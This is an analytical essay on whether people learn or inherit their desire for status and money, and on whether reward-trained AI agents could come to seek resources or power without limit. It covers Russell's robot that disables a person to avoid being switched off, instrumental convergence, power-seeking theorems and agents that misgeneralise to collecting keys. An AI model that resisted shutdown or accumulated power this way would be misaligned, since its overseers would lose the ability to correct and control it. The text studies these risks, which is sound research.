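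The models of Rayo and Becker and of Samuelson show that comparison would have been useful under certain conditions. They don't show that our ancestors lived under those conditions, that the necessary inherited differences existed, or that the benefits outweighed costs the models leave out, such as quarrels between neighbours. Rayo and Becker describe only where evolution would end up if it had enough time in an unchanging environment. Researchers also already knew that people get used to good fortune and compare themselves with others, so explaining those facts supports Rayo and Becker's theory less than correctly predicting something new would. The theory could be tested on its claim that long-standing inequality between neighbours hurts less than a recent reversal of fortune, though people might come to accept a familiar gap for other reasons.

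Rayo and Becker argue that habituation and comparison with peers are innate because young children show both and anthropologists have found them in every known culture. But children everywhere grow up among people who share food and attention unequally, so they could all learn that when others have more, there may be less for them, or that they could get more by asking. Dubey and colleagues suggest that a person might learn an aspiration level from peers, or adopt one from parents or culture. Even in Rayo and Becker's own model, the benchmark can be a forecast that a person has learned to make. In that case, evolution would have given people only the tendency to judge results against expectations, and they would learn from experience to compare themselves with neighbours.

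A learned concern with what others have should fade when it no longer predicts anything useful, much as the pigeons lost interest in tokens that bought nothing. An inherited concern should appear early, before it has brought any reward, and persist even if it never brings one. Evidence from children, other animals and small societies can help show whether the desire for status is learned or inherited.

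## Whether the want for status is inborn or learned

The want for status is harder to explain than the want for money. Rank has existed long enough that our ancestors could have evolved a want for it, but people could also learn to want it because it is useful.

*Is the Desire for Status a Fundamental Human Motive?* (Anderson, Hildreth and Howland, 2015) defines status as the respect, admiration and voluntary deference that people give to someone who seems able to help them reach their goals, which researchers also call prestige. Dominance works through fear, and *Dominance in humans* (Zeng, Cheng and Henrich) traces it to aggression, threats and intimidation. A surgeon whose colleagues ask for her advice has prestige, while a school bully has dominance. Theories of how people gain rank emphasise competence, conflict or both (Durkee, Lukaszewski and Buss, 2020, *Psychological foundations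 of human status allocation*). People might inherit a want for one kind of rank and learn to want the other.

### What would make the want for status fundamental

Anderson and colleagues set four criteria for a fundamental motive. Satisfying it must affect long-term well-being, not just mood. It must drive many kinds of behaviour, and it must not derive from another motive. It must also appear in people of different cultures, ages, sexes and personalities.

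They found a good deal of evidence that status meets these criteria. People whose friends, colleagues or neighbours respected them more were happier. On average, people one standard deviation higher in status were about 0.45 standard deviations higher in well-being. When business students moved into their first jobs, their happiness rose or fell with their status. In a survey of 1,500 office workers, seven in ten said they would give up a raise for a better job title. File clerks, for example, preferred the title "data storage specialist" to earning more.

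The weak point is the third criterion. Anderson and colleagues tested only whether people want status in order to belong. Status still predicted well-being after they accounted for how accepted and liked people felt, so people don't want respect just for company. But they might still want it for the other benefits it brings.

Nobody is born wanting money, yet the desire for it would pass much the same tests. Anderson and colleagues themselves say that the rewards of high status today, such as influence and better access to scarce resources, would probably make people want it even without an evolved motive. As with habituation and comparison, finding the desire in every culture is therefore weak evidence of where it comes from. *Fundamental social motives measured across forty-two cultures in two waves* covers seven motives, including status, but assumes from the start that all seven evolved.

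### Rank among infants, monkeys and foragers

Infants have had less time to learn what rank brings. In 2011, Lotte Thomsen and colleagues showed infants cartoons in which a large block and a small block, both with faces, met head-on while crossing a platform. Infants aged 10 to 13 months looked longer when the large block gave way than when the small one did, which suggests that they expected the large one to win. Eight-month-olds showed no such difference.

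This is evidence that people understand dominance early, but not that they want it. Even a ten-month-old may have learned about dominance from months of watching bigger people get their way. Ashley Thomas and colleagues came closer to measuring a preference in 2018, when they reported that toddlers aged 21 to 31 months preferred a puppet that others made way for, but not one that won by force. The toddlers may have an inborn liking for respected individuals, or they may have learned that such people make useful and safe companions.

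Rhesus monkeys also show a concern with rank, which they can't have picked up from human culture. In 2005, Robert Deaner and colleagues let male rhesus monkeys choose between juice alone and juice with a picture of another monkey. They varied the amount of juice to measure how much juice each picture was worth to the monkeys. The monkeys gave up some juice to see the faces of high-ranking males, but needed extra juice to look at low-ranking ones.

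The monkeys therefore treated information about high-ranking males as valuable. A monkey bitten by a high-ranking male could learn to watch such males, so the preference need not be inborn. The preference also doesn't show that the monkeys wanted high rank for themselves. To separate learning from inheritance, an experimenter would need to test monkeys that had never gained or lost anything because of another monkey's rank.

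Some foraging societies discourage people from seeking rank. The anthropologist Richard Lee bought a very large ox for a Christmas feast with the !Kung of the Kalahari, and they told him for days that it was thin and worthless. They later explained that they belittle every successful hunter's meat, because a young man who kills a lot of game may come to see himself as a chief and the others as his servants. Christopher Boehm found that followers in many small societies similarly join forces against anyone who tries to dominate them, at first with ridicule or disobedience, and in extreme cases by killing him.

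Boehm concluded that people inherit both a tendency to dominate and a dislike of being dominated, and that equality lasts only while the group enforces it. If nobody wanted to dominate, the group would have nothing to suppress. But people who try to dominate could also have learned, perhaps with younger siblings, that bossing others around works. Data on how often people keep trying after the group has punished every attempt would help separate the two explanations.

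People in these societies can still gain prestige. Anderson and colleagues note that hunting well can bring status in many small societies. A modest hunter can earn more respect than a boastful one, so the same want for respect could lead people to boast in one society and play down their success in another.

### More than others, or simply more

Sara Solnick and David Hemenway (1998) asked 257 students and staff at the Harvard School of Public Health whether they would rather earn $50,000 while others earned $25,000, or $100,000 while others earned $200,000, with prices the same in both cases. Half chose the lower income. People cared most about relative position when the choice concerned attractiveness or praise from a supervisor, and least when it concerned vacation time.

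Later surveys found a similar pattern. In Sweden, Fredrik Carlsson and colleagues found that people cared more about their relative position in income and the value of their car than in leisure and car safety. This could reflect an inborn concern with rank or the practical benefits of rank. Being better-looking than others helps someone find a partner, and getting more praise than colleagues may lead to a promotion, whereas a week at the beach is just as pleasant if everyone else has two. People may also have ignored the instruction about prices, because in real life they often have to outbid others for a house.

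Anderson and Hildreth (2016), in *Striving for superiority*, applied the method to status itself. They asked 715 Americans to imagine that status could be measured from 1 to 7. In option A, a person would have a status of 5 and others would average 6. In option B, others would average 4, and the person's own status would be between 5 and 3.33, depending on which version of the question they got. Anderson and Hildreth scored each choice with this formula:

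γ = ln(x_A / x_B) / ln(y_A / y_B)

Here x is the person's own status, y is the average status of others, and γ is how much relative status would have to matter for the two options to be equally good. When γ is 0, only absolute status matters, and when it is 1, only relative status does. If the person's own status in option B is 4.08, γ is ln(5/4.08) / ln(6/4), or 0.50.

The average score of 0.52 doesn't by itself show that people care about both equally, because the score is the average share of people who chose B across the range, and choosing at random would have given 0.50. The answers weren't all random, since the share choosing B fell from 75% when it meant no loss of absolute status to 27% when it meant the largest loss. But it is surprising that 27% still chose B there, because they took a status of 3.33 among people averaging 4 over a status of 5 among people averaging 6, which gave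 them less status and almost exactly the same ratio to others. Some may have looked at the gap in points, which is smaller in B, and others may have answered carelessly.

Anderson and Hildreth also ran an experiment with 226 students in groups of five. They gave each student a false status rating of 4 or 6 out of 7 and said that the others in the group averaged 4 or 6. Students felt no better when everyone had a 6 than when everyone had a 4. Students with a 6 felt better when the others averaged 4 than when they averaged 6, though this difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.051).

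The students believed the ratings would help decide who led a later group exercise, and a rating of 6 would improve someone's chances only if others were rated lower. Students who simply wanted to lead would have reacted in the same way, so this result doesn't show that people want to be above others regardless of how much respect they get.

People may also hide how much they want status. *Be careful what you wish for* found that people give less status to those who seem to want it. If people know this, surveys will understate how much they want status, whether that want is learned or inborn.

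### Cannell's drive to influence the future

Jacob Cannell and Steven Byrnes, who both write about AI and the brain, have proposed more exact explanations of where status-seeking comes from. Cannell holds that inborn drives such as hunger and thirst are soon satisfied, so they can't explain most of what people learn to do. He thinks the brain's main drive is for empowerment, roughly, having many possible futures within one's control.

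*All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* defines empowerment as the information-theoretic capacity of an agent's actuation channel. In other words, it measures how much difference the agent's choice of actions can make to what it later senses. Cannell, in *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, prefers a version that measures the effect on the world itself:

E = max I(A; S′)

A is the action, S′ is the resulting state of the world, and I is mutual information, which measures how much we learn about one by knowing the other. The maximum is over all ways of choosing actions. If each action has a predictable result, E is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different results the agent can bring about.

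Suppose an agent can stay still or move one square in any of four directions. In the middle of a room it can reach five squares, so its empowerment is log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. In a corner it can reach only three, which gives 1.58 bits. An agent that maximizes empowerment will move to the middle of the room even if there is nothing there.

The same calculation shows why such an agent might want status. If ten people will each do either of two things at someone's request, that person can bring about 2¹⁰ combinations, which adds 10 bits of empowerment. An eleventh follower adds another bit. Cannell argues that children first learn that their parents' beliefs and moods affect what happens to them, then try to influence those beliefs much as they earlier learned to control their own limbs. He thinks status-seeking grows out of this learning.

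Empowerment could also explain why people save more than they will ever spend, because money can go towards many different purchases until it is spent on one. Cannell accepts that a drive for long-term empowerment would never favour spending for its own sake, and he sees the same conflict when people choose between spending and saving. Empowerment fits misers better than cached value does, except for those who starve to death, since dying ends all their options.

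Whether this want has a limit depends on whether more money keeps adding options. If there were only 20 things to buy, someone who could afford all of them at once could choose among 2²⁰ combinations, and more money would add nothing. If each doubling of wealth doubled the number of possible futures, each doubling would always add one more bit.

Cannell's explanation therefore treats the want for status as learned, but it still relies on an inborn drive with no set point. That drive isn't for rank itself, since an empowered person has reason to outrank others only when their wishes conflict and one side has to give way.

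In *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety*, Byrnes objects that infants can't work out what will empower them. Even adults can't always tell, since lock picks might be useful in a city but are only extra weight on a remote mountain. Byrnes adds that newborn bats practise flapping their arms and newborn humans don't, although flapping is useless to both at that age. He concludes that animals inherit more specific drives. Cannell replies that an animal only has to estimate its options from what it knows so far, and that an agent seeking options in a bat's body would learn to flap.

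Sensorimotor AI's *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2026) describes David Abel's proof that no agent can maximise both its empowerment and its plasticity, which is roughly how much the world can shape what the agent does. Children need a lot of plasticity, so pure empowerment would be a poor guide for them. Cannell's theory partly allows for this, because he thinks intelligent agents seek surprises before control.

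### Byrnes's reward for approval

Byrnes agrees with Cannell that people learn to like money by using it. But he rejects the idea that they learn to want status only because it is useful. He now thinks that people innately find other people's approval rewarding, and that status-seeking develops from this.

Byrnes doesn't think genes could specify status itself as a goal. Each child has to learn concepts such as a colleague, a reputation or a good school, and the patterns of connections that store them differ from one brain to another. Genes can't refer to a pattern that doesn't exist yet, but they can build simple detectors. Byrnes cites evidence that people are born with a detector that responds to three dark blobs arranged roughly in a triangle, which usually turn out to be a face.

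Byrnes proposes that a circuit in the hypothalamus and brainstem uses simple signals of this kind to connect learned ideas about other people to an inborn reward. The reward comes when someone we like or admire seems to feel good about us, and it is stronger if that person matters more to us. Disapproval works in the opposite direction. He thinks this one reward has several effects:

- People seek prestige, because it feels good when others admire them.
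- They try to get credit and avoid blame.
- They follow the norms of people they admire, and criticise those who break them.
- They feel pride when they imagine how an admired person would see them, even if nobody is watching.

In Byrnes's view, the reward for approval is inborn, but experience determines whose approval counts and what wins it, so one teenager might seek approval by skateboarding and another by studying philosophy. People can also learn to compare themselves with others. Two friends can approve of each other equally, but if a group admires only its best skateboarder, its members will compete. This doesn't explain dominance, for which Byrnes suggests a separate drive to be feared.

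The main weakness of the case for an inborn want is that nobody has identified the circuit. Byrnes relies on indirect evidence, including his belief that some people care more about status than others partly because of their genes. He argues that if people wanted status only as a means to other things, it is hard to see why such differences would be heritable. Cannell replies that genes could affect status-seeking indirectly, for example by making one child more curious about objects and less interested in influencing people. Twin studies find that nearly every psychological trait is partly heritable, so heritability alone can't show whether the want for status is inborn.

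The theory also leaves open whether the want for status has a limit. Approval could stop being rewarding once someone has enough of it, or every new compliment could be rewarding.

### A lone dissenter and an unknown author

Suppose an employee refuses on principle to sign a harmless but false statement, knowing that all her colleagues will despise her for it. If people want status only because it is useful, she is making a mistake, or following a habit of honesty that used to bring rewards. The habit should weaken if honesty keeps bringing her scorn. Empowerment doesn't easily explain her refusal either, because she loses influence and protects nobody. Cannell could answer that a reputation for firmness will help her later.

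Byrnes can explain her refusal as pride. She may imagine the approval of a grandparent or even a fictional character, and care about it more than her colleagues' contempt. But this explanation is almost too easy, because we can suppose that any dissenter has an imagined admirer. A fairer test would be whether she wavers when she learns that the person she most admires would have signed.

Suppose a novelist publishes under a false name, tells nobody, and reads in the newspaper that people love the book. On Cannell's view, she should care about the book's influence, and she should be just as satisfied by a hated book that changed as many minds. On Byrnes's view, she should enjoy the praise, though less than if she heard it in person. If she has only learned that praise is useful, her pleasure should fade as she finds that this praise brings her nothing.

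Anderson and colleagues report that people give more to charity when others can see them, which all three views can explain. Wikipedia is a closer test because many editors use pseudonyms. In a field experiment published in 2017, Jana Gallus gave symbolic awards to new editors of the German edition and found that this raised the share who stayed active by about 20%. The awards brought no money and could hardly help a career, so the result counts against the idea that people want recognition only when they expect it to be useful. But the editors may have brought a habit of valuing praise from ordinary life.

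### Observations that would separate the explanations

The table below compares these explanations with the kind of inborn want for rank that evolutionary models of comparison suggest. "Learned usefulness" means people value money and status only because both have led to other rewards.

| Observation | Learned usefulness | Empowerment | Inborn reward for approval | Inborn want for rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
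| Wealth no one can see | Wanted for what it may buy | Wanted for the options it gives | Wanted for what it may buy, with some pride from imagined admiration | Satisfying if the owner knows that others have less |
| Life alone | Stores stay useful, but status-seeking fades | Stores and tools matter, but status doesn't | Keeps up standards for an imagined audience | Wants rank but can't get it |
| Holding the top rank | Stops climbing when more status brings nothing | Keeps seeking influence | Still wants approval from admired people | Content while the lead is safe |
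| All purchasable needs met | Earns much less, perhaps after a delay | Earns while money adds options | Earns if others admire it | Earns if money decides rank |
| A society without money | Seeks whatever brings rewards there | Seeks allies, skills and stores | Seeks whatever people admire, including modesty | Seeks rank even where it brings no benefit |

There is little direct evidence about how much people value wealth that others don't know about. Anderson and colleagues report that among the Tsimane', who forage and farm in the Amazon, men who earn more spend a larger share of their income on conspicuous items such as watches and radios. This suggests that being seen to have wealth matters to these men, but it doesn't show how much they would value money they had to keep secret. An experimenter could test this by offering people a choice between a prize that their friends would hear about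 and a somewhat larger one that they had to hide.

Life in isolation is even harder to study. Hermits choose to leave society, so they may never have cared much about status, and castaways are rare and usually short of food. An experimenter could at least check whether people who spend several weeks alone keep up habits that are rewarding only when others are watching.

On whether people want the top rank, Anderson and colleagues cite the economist Robert Frank, who found that firms pay their most productive workers less than they contribute. Frank suggested that these workers accept lower pay because they would lose their high standing if they moved to a better firm. That fits a want for rank, but the best worker in a small firm also has more influence and gets more admiration there. In studies of preferred rank by Anderson, Willer and colleagues, 88% of people wanted the highest or second-highest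 rank in a laboratory group, but only 55% wanted to be at or near the top of groups they already belonged to.

The best evidence about what happens once needs are met comes from lottery winners and pigeons. Many lottery winners stop working or work less, and pigeons earned far fewer tokens when food and water were free. Both results fit the learned usefulness explanation. They also fit the empowerment explanation if more money or tokens would have added few options. The pigeons had no audience or rivals, so we can't tell from their behaviour what people would do for approval or rank.

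People in foraging societies seek respect even without money, and a group can make modesty a way to earn respect. This fits an inborn reward for approval well, but someone who had learned that boasting leads to ridicule would behave the same way. An inherited want is hard to identify even in very young children, because parents tend to feed and comfort a baby while they admire it, so the baby could have learned to want admiration.

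## The argument from human insatiability to trained AI

If people never have enough money because reward taught them to value it, AI agents that learn from reward might come to want money, computing power or influence in the same way. The argument has four premises:

1. Human insatiability arises because reinforcement learning gives lasting value to general means, such as money.
2. AI training has the same ingredients: reward, and means that help with many different tasks.
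3. Under those conditions, the value of the means becomes lasting and has no upper limit.
4. Wants that depend on comparison need an evolutionary history, which AI lacks.

If all four are true, trained agents should develop the learned kind of insatiable want but not the comparative kind.

Premises 2 and 3 are enough to predict that AI agents will want means without limit. The human case is only evidence for premise 3, because people are the best-known example of a reinforcement learner surrounded by general means. If evolution made people insatiable, the human case no longer supports premise 3, but that doesn't show the prediction is false. Premise 4 only rules out that AI agents will also have comparative wants, and it may be wrong, since an AI might pick up such wants from human writing or from competing with other agents.

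### The case that ambition comes from evolution

People who stress that AI never evolved usually want to show that it isn't dangerous. In the 2019 Scientific American article *Don't Fear the Terminator*, the neuroscientist Tony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun argued that we confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate because the two went together in our primate ancestors. They wrote that intelligence gives an animal the means to reach a goal, but not the goal itself. Natural selection gave animals a survival instinct, but AI systems never went through it.

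Their evidence comes from other intelligent animals. Female Asian elephants live in cooperative groups without clear hierarchies, while males often fight for dominance because only the strongest can mate. This suggests that the drive to dominate depends more on what helped an animal reproduce than on how clever it is. But an animal or machine that starts without the drive could still learn it. Female elephants may gain little from high rank, so they may have had no reason to learn to want it.

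Heylighen (2026) argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that living things must keep rebuilding themselves from scarce resources, and that evolution has equipped them with inner signals that steer them away from fatal mistakes. A bitter taste, for example, makes an animal spit out a poisonous berry. Competition also left animals with a drive to get as many resources as they can and keep them from rivals, which Heylighen thinks is why people compete for wealth, power and status. AI systems survive in the market by being useful to people, so he expects them to be submissive, even slavishly so. In his view, they have acquired preferences but have no drive of their own.

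If Heylighen is right, premise 1 is false and neither kind of insatiable want should reappear in AI. But he also describes reinforcement learning as a faster form of the trial and error that drives evolution, in which only successful responses survive. If gathering resources often helps an AI system succeed, training could strengthen that response even though the system has no body to keep alive.

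### Russell's coffee robot

*Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* records the online argument that followed the 2019 article. The computer scientist Stuart Russell described a robot rewarded only for fetching coffee. A person nearby might switch the robot off before it gets the coffee, and the robot can press a button that switches off the person. Russell said the robot's best plan is to press the button, however small the risk of being switched off, even though nobody has given it a survival instinct or a desire for power.

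If there is a 1% chance that the person will switch it off, the robot can expect a reward of 0.99 by going straight for the coffee and 1 by pressing the button first. Pressing is best at any level of risk only if it doesn't reduce the robot's reward. If it delays the coffee by one step and the discount factor is 0.98, pressing brings a reward of only 0.98, and the robot does better to leave the person alone. Zador similarly said that attacking people would rarely be the best plan because they retaliate. Russell replied that his example described one particular problem, to show that such behaviour doesn't require emotions.

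LeCun answered that the robot's reason to protect itself disappears once it has delivered the coffee. But some tasks never end, and another participant gave the example of an AI told to make as much money as possible on the stock market.

LeCun thought that only very foolish designers would give a powerful machine an open-ended goal without safeguards. Russell pointed out that Facebook, where LeCun worked, had once maximised clicks and had to stop because that was the wrong objective. LeCun could fairly reply that Facebook corrected the mistake. LeCun also argued that goals an agent adopts as a means to other goals are much weaker than built-in ones, since otherwise orangutans would try to dominate each other. But orangutans live mostly alone, so they may have little use for dominance.

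### How training could turn a means into a goal

Russell's robot works out that it should press the button. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, describe how training could instead make gathering resources a goal in its own right. They expect agents to learn the goals that most consistently go along with reward. Suppose one task rewards an agent for running a shop, another for testing software and a third for organising a conference. All three require resources, so reward would strengthen the goal of getting resources in every task, but each task's own goal in only one.

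Ngo and colleagues compare this to how people evolved a desire for social approval because approval went along with reproductive success. This comparison treats AI training as the counterpart of evolution, whereas premise 1 treats it as the counterpart of learning during a person's life. If they are right, we can learn something about AI even from an evolved human want, because evolution and training could both build in a want for whatever regularly led to success. Training might do this more easily than evolution. Byrnes argued that genes can't refer directly to concepts a child has yet to learn, but training can adjust an AI's response to a concept such as money after the AI has learned it.

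Ngo and colleagues also suggest that such goals might have no limit because a goal with fewer restrictions can be simpler for a network to represent. InstructGPT, a language model trained to follow instructions in English, also followed them in French. By the same reasoning, "get resources" may be easier to learn than "get resources until this task has enough".

Training could still teach an agent to stop gathering once it has enough, because gathering more takes time from the task and so earns less reward. But the agent can learn this only if it sometimes has more than it needs during training. Ngo and colleagues cite an agent that learned to open boxes where keys were scarce. When keys were plentiful, it kept collecting ones it couldn't use.

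### What carries over from one task to the next

People can save money from one year to the next, but many AI training episodes end with a reset. An agent that has finished one programming task may start the next with the same tools and budget as before, so it gains nothing by saving.

Suppose an episode lasts ten steps and each step of work earns a reward of 1. The agent can spend one step fetching a tool that doubles the reward for every later step. Fetching the tool first earns it 18 instead of 10. With two steps left, it earns 2 either way, and with one step left, it loses 1 by fetching the tool. After thousands of episodes, the agent may have a strong habit of looking for tools at the start of every task, but it has never earned anything by building up a stock that outlasts the task.

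Such training rewards general means but not accumulation, so Premise 2 is only partly true of it. The premise fits better when an agent works on the same project for months or keeps its earnings from one job to the next.

Another difference is that many training methods don't leave the agent with a stored value like the one the child learned for the lunch coin. In actor-critic methods, one part of the system, the actor, chooses actions, while another, the critic, estimates how much reward usually follows. After each action, the actor's settings θ change by:

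Δθ = α (G − V(s)) ∇ log π(a | s)

Here G is the discounted reward that followed, V(s) is the critic's estimate for situation s, and α is again the learning rate. π(a | s) is the probability that the actor takes action a in situation s, and the last term gives the direction of change that makes the action more likely. If the critic's estimate was 5, a G of 7 makes the action more likely and a G of 4 makes it less likely.

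The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio said in the 2019 debate, while discussing a different question, that the critic is not the actor's objective. The critic only provides a baseline that makes the updates less erratic, and developers can discard it when training ends. The trained system may then have no stored estimate of what money is worth, but the actor may still have a habit of getting money.

Such a habit could last longer in an AI than in an animal, because the AI may have stopped learning. The pigeons gave up on worthless tokens because they were still learning. Ngo and colleagues assume for simplicity that AI systems stop learning once people start using them, and Heylighen notes that the networks in language models don't change in response to users' messages. A model like this might work out during one conversation that money has become useless, but it would start the next with the same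 tendencies.

### Whether agents want what training rewards

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) argues that rewarding an agent doesn't usually make it want reward. Suppose someone trains an AI by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a can. The reward strengthens whatever led the AI to notice the trash and pick it up. Thoughts about the button didn't lead to that behavior, so training gives the AI no reason to seize the button and press it.

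Turner points out that when training selects the agents that get the most reward, it also selects for anything that goes along with reward. If the goal is the only red object in a room, every agent that reaches it has also reached something red. Similarly, evolution selected our ancestors for reproductive success, but people don't mainly care about reproductive success.

Turner's argument applies most clearly to methods that adjust an agent's actions directly. It doesn't apply to value iteration, which calculates the best plan from a complete table of situations and rewards. If a drug on the other side of the world were rewarding enough, an agent using value iteration would travel there to get it. Turner thinks real agents won't try every option. *When is reward ever the optimization target?* reports that the writer Gwern disagreed, saying reward is the target for a broad range of methods.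 Turner has since become less sceptical, because language models learn what reward is before their reinforcement training begins.

If Turner is right, we can't tell what an agent will want just from the means it was using when it was rewarded. But money could be like the red object. If getting money regularly comes before reward, training might strengthen the pursuit of money itself, and the agent might keep pursuing it after it stopped being useful. Turner thinks people acquire many of their values, such as caring about dogs, through reinforcement.

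A means can also become part of the reward by mistake. Marklund and colleagues describe an AI assistant that learns what Alice likes from her choices. If she chooses vegetables, she may enjoy them or only want to be healthy. Common methods of learning rewards from people's choices don't distinguish between these motives, so an agent that learns from people who seek money could end up with a reward for money itself.

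These objections show that premise 3 is too strong as a general rule. Training could produce a lasting desire for a means, depending on which tasks the agent practises, whether it ever has a surplus, and what else accompanies reward.

### Wanting resources and planning to get them

An agent could also seek resources only because it has worked out that they would help it achieve its goals. Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different goals have reason to seek the same means. It would hold even if everyone were content with a modest income. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) criticizes most commentators on AI risk for relying on this thesis and paying little attention to natural selection.

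The thesis doesn't require an inner drive either. *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals* (Fourie, 2025) compares an AI system to a bed, whose purpose comes from the people who make and use it, not from the wood. An AI system's goals come from outside, but a system with a long-term goal still needs certain things to reach it. So even if Heylighen is right that AI has no drive of its own, it could still have reason to seek resources.

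A planner will usually stop acquiring resources sooner than an agent that wants them for their own sake. Suppose a delivery has a 10% chance of failing, and each spare vehicle halves the remaining risk. The first spare lowers the risk by 5 percentage points, the sixth by 0.16 and the seventh by 0.08. If arranging each spare also adds 0.1 points of risk, a planner will stop at six. If spares had no drawbacks, it would always have some reason to get another, but the benefit would soon be tiny. An agent that found vehicles rewarding in themselves might keep collecting them after making the delivery.

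Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, examines when planning favours power. He imagines an agent that always chooses whatever it expects to serve its goals best, but whose goals we know almost nothing about. He defines power as the range of results, including chances of results, that the agent can bring about. If one choice keeps open every possibility that another does and adds more, the agent is more likely to take it. If the choice improves the agent's chances whatever it wants, as money or computing power might, the agent is almost certain to take it and may even accept some risk to get this kind of power.

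But most real choices open some possibilities and close others. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. One choice lets the agent rule out any one of them and leaves the other nine equally likely, at about 11% each. Another lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 25%, with about 8% for each of the rest. An agent that dislikes only one outcome will prefer the first choice, while an agent that likes only one will prefer the second. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of choices by power can predict what such agents will do unless we know more about their goals.

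The prediction is stronger for an agent that could gain almost total control. Nearly any goal would then give the agent reason to take control, unless it already expected to do very well or the risks were high. Tarsney thinks the thesis may predict little in a world more like ours, where even the most powerful people face rivals and give up a quiet life for their position. Even in his model, an agent that can already guarantee its favourite outcome gains nothing from more power.

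### Critics of the power-seeking theorems

In 2021, Turner and colleagues proved that under most ways of assigning rewards, an agent does best by keeping its options open. In a simple case, an agent can either shut down for good or settle in any of three other states. If we assign four different rewards to these four states at random, shutdown has the highest reward a quarter of the time, so the agent does better by staying on in the other three-quarters of cases.

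Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, asks what happens if we replace shutdown with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states where the agent can only do things like count sheep. If Dreamland has twelve states and there are three others, the best state is in Dreamland 80% of the time. By the same state-counting reasoning used for shutdown, most agents would go there and never leave. If that is right, the danger is easy to remove. But if a clever agent would treat all the sheep-counting states as alike, we can't learn much about shutdown by counting states either.

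Thorstad also objects that training doesn't assign goals at random. Thinking of more crimes a decent person could commit doesn't make that person more likely to commit one. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. An agent could likewise find power useful without seeking enough of it to take control from humanity.

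This weakens the case for catastrophe more than the case for acquisitiveness, since most people who would never rob a bank still want more money. Tarsney doesn't claim that real AI systems will have anything like random goals. To show that language models understand human values, Thorstad told GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligence trying to cure cancer and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research. It said no and gave sensible moral reasons. That shows it can recognise a terrible plan, but not how it would behave if a less obvious abuse of power helped it with its work.

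Heylighen rejects instrumental convergence for a different reason. He argues that no agent could work out how to remove every obstacle to a plan, because nobody could even list them all. The list would include termites, rust, lightning and sunspots. But being unable to foresee obstacles may be a reason to gather resources. A family saves money because it doesn't know whether the roof or the car will need repair first, and an agent that can't foresee its problems could have the same reason to build up a general reserve.

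### How much the human case can prove

If instrumental convergence holds, AI agents might seek resources whatever the origin of human insatiability. The human case is better evidence about whether learning can make an agent value a means for its own sake than about whether AI agents will seek resources. We can illustrate the difference with invented probabilities.

Suppose we start with a 0.5 probability that this kind of learning generally produces lasting wants for means. If it does, let the probability that people would be insatiable be 0.95. If it doesn't, people might still be insatiable because of evolved drives, and we can set that probability at 0.7. When we observe that people are insatiable, our belief that learning has this effect becomes:

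(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.7) = 0.58

The observation hardly changes our belief, because we would probably have seen it either way. If we could rule out evolved drives, the 0.7 might fall to 0.1, and our belief would rise to 0.90.

| Chance that people would be insatiable even if learning didn't generally have this effect | Our belief in the effect if people are insatiable | Our belief in the effect if they are not |
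|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.58 | 0.14 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.05 |

The last column matters because only a minority of people in the lottery study chose the largest prize. If this means that people in general are not insatiable, the human case would be evidence against the learned explanation.

An evolved origin would therefore weaken the evidence without showing that AI is safe. Suppose there is also a 0.5 chance that a particular agent's training resembles human learning closely enough for any such effect to carry over. The chance that the agent learns a lasting want for resources is then about 0.29 if evolved drives remain a good explanation of human insatiability, and 0.45 if we have ruled them out. If there is also an independent 0.3 chance that the agent seeks resources because its plans require them, the chance that it seeks them for at least one of these reasons is 0.50 in the first case and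 0.62 in the second. Ruling out evolved drives would therefore raise the estimate by only 0.12, so experiments on AI agents themselves could be much more informative.

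## Whether trained agents come to want means for their own sake

An AI agent may gather more than it needs because someone told it to, because gathering used to bring reward, or because it values what it gathers for its own sake. An agent following an instruction should stop when the instruction changes. An agent gathering out of habit should do so mainly in situations that resemble training. An agent that wants a means for its own sake should find new ways to get it and give up other rewards to do so. No single experiment described below tests all three predictions, but several make one explanation or another less likely.

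### Agents that collected spare keys

In the experiment closest to the human case, Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents to play a maze game that Matthew Barnett had suggested in 2019 (*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2021). The agent picks up any key it touches. If it reaches a chest while holding a key, the chest opens and the key disappears. The agent is rewarded for each chest it opens, but not for collecting keys.

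In training, every maze had twice as many chests as keys. An agent could therefore treat keys as the goal and lose almost nothing, because every key could open a chest and the agent would soon run into one. After 200 million steps of training, the researchers put the agents in new mazes with twice as many keys as chests, so half of the keys were useless. The agents routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests.

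The spare keys brought no reward, and collecting them delayed the chests. But the discount factor was 0.999, so delaying a chest by 50 steps reduced its value by only about 5%. Even if the agents had encountered spare keys in training, it would have only weakly discouraged them from collecting the keys.

We can rule out an instruction, because these agents used no language, and a fixed sequence of movements, because they still found their way to the keys in new mazes. But they may have learned something simpler than a want for keys. The game displayed the keys an agent already had in a corner of the screen, and the researchers noticed that agents sometimes got distracted by these pictures and spent the rest of the episode trying to reach them. This behavior fits an agent drawn to anything that looks like a key better than one that wanted to own more keys, which would have no reason to chase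 those it already had.

The experiment also couldn't show whether agents would want keys without limit, because each maze held a fixed number and an agent could do no more than collect them all. Langosco and colleagues report much lower average reward in the mazes with many keys, but they don't give the number of chests, so we can't tell how much of the loss came from chasing keys.

Other games in the same study suggest that usefulness isn't the reason such a goal persists. In one, a coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When the researchers moved it, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end as before. The end of the level isn't a means to anything, but it had coincided with reward, as the red object did in Turner's example. If agents keep pursuing keys for the same reason, training could give them lasting attachments to money, but also to things that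 nobody would think of as resources.

Langosco and colleagues also found that the actor and the critic in the coin game had learned different substitutes for the coin. The actor headed right, while the critic assigned a high value to a particular location. So a high stored value for something doesn't reliably show that the agent will pursue it.

### How much surplus an agent has to practise with

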